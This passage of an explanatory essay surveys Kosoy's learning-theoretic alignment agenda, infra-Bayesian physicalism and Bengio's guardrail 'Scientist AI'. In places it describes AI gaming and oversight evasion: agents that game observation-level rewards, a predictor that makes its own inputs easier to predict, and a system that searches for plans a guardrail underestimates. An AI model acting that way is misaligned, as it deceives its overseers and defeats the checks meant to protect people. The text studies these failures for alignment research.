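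This partly supports the opposing view. Any model that predicts observations under every policy gives each instrumental state a reward, so a new physics causes no ontological crisis, and better prediction makes the reward more accurate. But the designer still has to choose the experiment. Taking down any screen and looking behind it would expose the staged video but not a plywood bridge, while driving a lorry across would expose the plywood but not a girder that will fail next winter. A more capable robot would also be better at building whatever passes the chosen experiment with the least effort.

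### How fast an agent can learn such a goal

Kosoy's main result concerns a setting where the agent can see the state but not what the state is worth. For example, a robot has to sort solid gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see each ball's colour and size but doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can find out by experimenting with a ball, and then sort by sight.

The agent in the proof draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. It then stops to run the experiment, updates its beliefs and draws again. Experiments interrupt the robot's sorting and so reduce its reward, but without them it could sort the balls into the wrong bins forever.

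Theorem 2 bounds the regret, averaged over time and over the prior, as the agent becomes more patient. The discount factor $\gamma$, by which each later round counts for less, approaches 1. In that limit, regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})(D_{\text{MB}}+1)(D_{\text{RVO}}+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

The bound depends on the following quantities:

- $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest time the experiment takes on average, from any state.
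- $\tau$ measures how much total reward can depend on the state the agent starts from. It stays finite only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.
- $D_{\text{MB}}$ and $D_{\text{RVO}}$ are two measures of how varied the possible reward functions are. For the sorting robot, the variety comes from not knowing which metal is heavier.

With a visible reward, the corresponding bound has a square root instead of a cube root. If we ignore constants and the logarithm, making an agent a thousand times more patient cuts the bound by a factor of about 32 if the agent sees its reward and by a factor of 10 if it has to experiment. The variety of possible laws of motion doesn't affect the leading term, but Kosoy notes that it affects a smaller term, which could still matter in practice because a realistic model may have an enormous number of states.

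So learning theory can cover some goals about things the agent doesn't perceive, though learning is slower. The guarantee assumes that the reward function $R$ is given, that the true environment is among the hypotheses, and that no mistake is permanent.

### Goals that no experiment can measure

Instrumental rewards can't express a preference about something that leaves no observable trace, and they can also have trouble expressing preferences about the agent's own destruction. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save a person from assassins only by blocking the bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same "dead" observation forever afterwards, death is a single instrumental state with a single reward, so the robot can't prefer dying to save the person over dying without saving them.

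One repair is to let the agent model itself as a ghost that can still watch the world but no longer act, for example through a video of the room that continues after the robot shuts down. Kosoy considers this fragile. Another is to let the designer assign different rewards to dead states that look the same, but this gives up any guarantee of learning. A third is to let the robot delegate irreversible decisions to an advisor. She expects that this would allow a proof of a reasonable regret bound, and that such an agent would help to shut itself down if the advisor's actions indicated that it should.

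Designers also lack a natural way to write these rewards down. De Blanc's method can transfer a reward from one model to another, but Kosoy sees no reason why the result should satisfy the affine condition. She suggests looking for the shortest program that specifies both an experiment and its scoring, and that matches the designer's rewards in the original model. But deciding which rewards people would want outside that model is the pointers problem again, and choosing the shortest program just assumes that it gives the rewards they would want.

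Later work on hidden rewards starts from the designer's ontology instead and translates the true environment into it. But the real world may not fit an ontology that only reflects what an agent values. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore looks for ontologies that rule out no possible observations but still allow for learning and for rewards the agent doesn't see. Kosoy has since found ways to construct many such ontologies, and Gergely Szűcs has been developing the theory.

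### Valuing the computations that the universe runs

AIXI describes every hypothesis in terms of its own actions and observations, which gives its camera a special role in physics. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a forum post from April 2025, gives the example of believing that a fundamental constant of nature will double if every pixel of the camera turns the same colour. AIXI can add this exception to a hypothesis with a short piece of code, but the exception is extremely complicated to state in terms of particles and fields, because one first has to describe the camera.

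Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, removes this privilege by making computations the basic objects of value. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* starts from a set $\Gamma$, whose members each give a possible answer to every computation under consideration. One member might give 63 for 7 × 9 and another 42. A history of the physical universe is compatible with a subset $\alpha$ of $\Gamma$. If every member of $\alpha$ gives the same answer to a computation, the universe runs that computation, because a different answer would have changed something physical. If the members disagree, nothing in the universe depends on the answer.

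An operation called the bridge transform uses the agent's joint beliefs about physics and mathematics to determine which computations the universe runs. The agent's loss function, a utility function with the sign reversed, depends only on which computations run and on their outputs. A person's experience of crossing a bridge counts as a computation, so the loss can depend on it whether or not a camera records it. To make the loss depend on the bridge itself, the designer could refer to a simulation of the ordinary physics that engineers use to describe bridges.

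All physicalist agents have loss functions with the same domain, so one can define exactly what it means for two of them to have the same goal. The domain also stays the same when an agent's theory of physics changes. The main drawback is philosophical, since designers have to accept that everything worth caring about is a matter of which computations run. Someone also still has to specify which computations matter.

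The original version of the framework also placed an odd restriction on what an agent could want. Its bridge transform could show that the universe runs a computation, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal more. Infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case, and here the worst case always included every extra computation that might be running.

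Suppose a mind in agony counts as a loss of 5 if the universe runs it and 0 if it doesn't. The agent always allows for the possibility that the universe runs the mind, so it expects a loss of 5 whatever it does and has no reason to prevent the agony. The framework could faithfully represent only monotone loss functions, which never increase when the universe runs more computations. Many people would disagree with what such a function implies, which is that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome and even a life of agony can't be worse than not living. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the restriction "bizarre" and says it has only speculative explanations for it.

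*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a new bridge transform that starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the agent's beliefs allow. An agent can then believe that certain programs aren't running and try to keep it that way. But the new transform loses the expected property that more information only rules possibilities out. For example, if a computation has two possible answers and an agent is completely ignorant of how physics relates to the answer, the agent concludes with confidence that the universe doesn't run the computation. If its beliefs then narrow to one of the answers, it concludes that the universe does run the computation, a possibility it had excluded.

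According to the post, the biggest remaining hole in the theory is that it has no connection to learning theory. Nobody has yet defined regret for physicalist agents in a way that lets them learn, let alone proved a bound. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the framework to physics, calls it "still somewhat tentative". Kosoy's programme therefore has guarantees for agents whose rewards are functions of what they observe, a slower guarantee for goals that an experiment can measure, and none yet for physicalism, the framework that gives agents the most freedom in what to value.

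### Finding the user and the user's values

Physicalist Superimitation is Kosoy's sketch of an AI system that would use the whole theory. "Superimitation" means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals much more effectively. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* specifies what the system should maximise in a few steps, which apply separately to each hypothesis about the universe:

1. Find all the agents, by working out which computations the universe runs and measuring how far each one counts as an agent.
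2. Pick out the user from among them, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or several.
3. Infer the user's utility function from the user's policy.

The system then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior. For each hypothesis, it uses the utility of the user it found in that hypothesis.

The proposal uses cause and effect to identify the user. Suppose the system starts up in a room with one person, who reads everything the system prints and whose actions it mostly sees through a camera. Each affects the other quickly and directly, and no other agent has such a short causal loop with the system in its early history. The system would serve the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing what they want.

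In Kosoy's proposal, the user is a program that the universe runs, and the camera only provides evidence about it. The program also includes what the user would do in situations that never arise, which no recording could show. This is meant to avoid the mistake of the classifier that learned to recognise labelled recordings instead of bridges. Kosoy raises a similar worry about a system that receives signals from sensors on a person's muscles, since it might learn to refer to the sensors.

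If the proposal worked, better learning would make the system safer, because as its beliefs about physics and people became more accurate, so would its beliefs about who the user is and what they want. The designers would define an agent, a user and a utility function, and the system would learn the rest. However, the proposal depends heavily on those definitions, and the measure of agency is least reliable for people who make systematic mistakes.

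The system's beliefs could also go wrong even if its ordinary predictions are accurate. An influential AI that puts itself at the centre of its hypotheses may give a lot of weight to the idea that somebody is simulating it to manipulate it, while its less influential user gives that idea little weight. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, would reach similar conclusions. Even if the conjecture is true, it applies here only if people resemble physicalist agents, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open.

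The proposal remains informal. Kosoy plans to develop it through simplified mathematical models and then increasingly realistic ones, but gives priority to the general theory. She is fairly optimistic that the programme will lead to a solution, but much less sure that it will arrive in time. In a later review of the overview's progress, she reported that the search for compact languages to describe the world was still very much open and that more problems were ready to work on than there were researchers.

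### What each side of the dispute would mean for research

If greater predictive power makes an agent with an observation-level objective more dangerous and doesn't give it a world-level one, a learning guarantee can't show that a system is safe until someone has shown what the system's objective refers to. Publishing the guarantee may increase the risk if it helps others build more capable systems with poor objectives. Kosoy thinks current deep-learning methods may already come close to the rich but manageable prior her theory needs, yet she gives a mathematical theory of deep learning low priority, partly because a breakthrough there could greatly increase what AI systems can do.

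If a good enough world model makes goals about the world easy to state, learning guarantees can provide most of what alignment needs, and problems 1 and 2 deserve most of the effort. But these guarantees would have to differ in kind from the ones learning theorists usually prove. A model can satisfy a bound on its errors in predicting frames without representing girders at all. That view needs a theorem showing that the learned model determines whether the bridge is sound, and that the agent learns such a model fast enough to be useful in practice. Kosoy's Theorem 2 is an early example, since it covers what the agent learns about its reward as well as what it learns to predict.

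Kosoy rejects a strict choice between the two kinds of research. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that every fundamental question about agents matters for alignment. If an AI system lacks some important aspect of agency, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems. If it has that aspect but nobody understands how, it is probably unaligned, because only a small share of possible systems are aligned. One result can also serve several purposes. Infra-Bayesianism began as an answer to non-realizability, and it later made it possible to define which computations the universe runs. That definition is part of an answer to value ontology.

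The argument assumes that designers can't reliably make a system safe without understanding everything important about it. Engineers built steam engines for a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics, though some boilers burst during that time. Kosoy would presumably answer that people can't risk a comparable failure with a very capable AI system. That makes theory more valuable, but it doesn't show that only a complete theory could prevent such a failure.

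Demski and Garrabrant instead divide the problems of an agent that is part of its world into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (getting a more capable successor or machine to pursue one's goals) and subsystem alignment (keeping an agent's own parts from working against it). They put non-realizability and ontological crises under world-models, and wireheading and the learning of human values under delegation. Their division therefore treats keeping a goal meaningful when the agent's understanding of physics changes as part of learning, but treats getting the right goal into the machine as a separate problem. They warn against treating the four areas as cleanly separate, so they agree with Kosoy that one can't finish the predictor and then just attach a goal to it.

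Critics of the programme have mostly questioned its priority. One reviewer of the overview in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* thinks that safety research based on AIXI is overrated compared with plans to automate alignment research. Another asks what the automated researchers would do, and suggests they might work on the problems Kosoy lists. If AI systems become good at mathematics, the shortage of researchers may matter less, but people would still have to judge whether a definition of "user" or "agent" captures what they mean, because a proof can't settle that.

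### Using a predictor without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including Michael Cohen and Sören Mindermann, proposed building the most capable systems without goals. Their "Scientist AI" has one main part that generates theories that might explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It is supposed to have no preferences about what happens in the world, including the effects of its answers. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

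Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring such a system's probabilities closer to the correct ones, which would make the guardrail safer. The argument about the screen wouldn't apply to this system, because it applies only to a planner that chooses actions for their effect on a score. But it is uncertain whether training can produce a predictor with no such planner inside it. A system that earned reward for each correct prediction over time could increase its reward by making the world more predictable, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent programmed its own inputs. The designers therefore have to train the system to give accurate answers without rewarding it for the consequences of giving them.

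The guardrail also needs a concept of harm that refers to the world. Bengio and colleagues want the system to treat human statements as data to explain, so it learns that somebody wrote "the bridge is safe" without taking this as proof that the bridge is safe. The truth of the sentence is then a latent variable in the system's theories. This is a reasonable way to handle mistaken labels, but the designers still need assurance that the variable attached to the sentence represents the bridge's safety and not a careful person's opinion of it.

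Small errors also matter because a guardrail has to assess many actions. Suppose it allows any action with a chance of serious harm below one in 10,000. If another system takes 1,000 independent actions just under that limit, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is almost 10 per cent, even if every estimate is correct. If the other system can also search for plans whose risk the guardrail underestimates, it can exploit the guardrail's errors as the bridge robot exploited its classifier's.

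Kosoy's programme focuses on agents because she expects that protecting people from unaligned AI will require a system that makes and carries out its own plans. Bengio and colleagues would leave planning to people and less trusted systems, and use the predictor to block dangerous plans. Their approach needs a much narrower statement of human values than Physicalist Superimitation does, because it only has to recognise serious harm, not work out everything a user wants.
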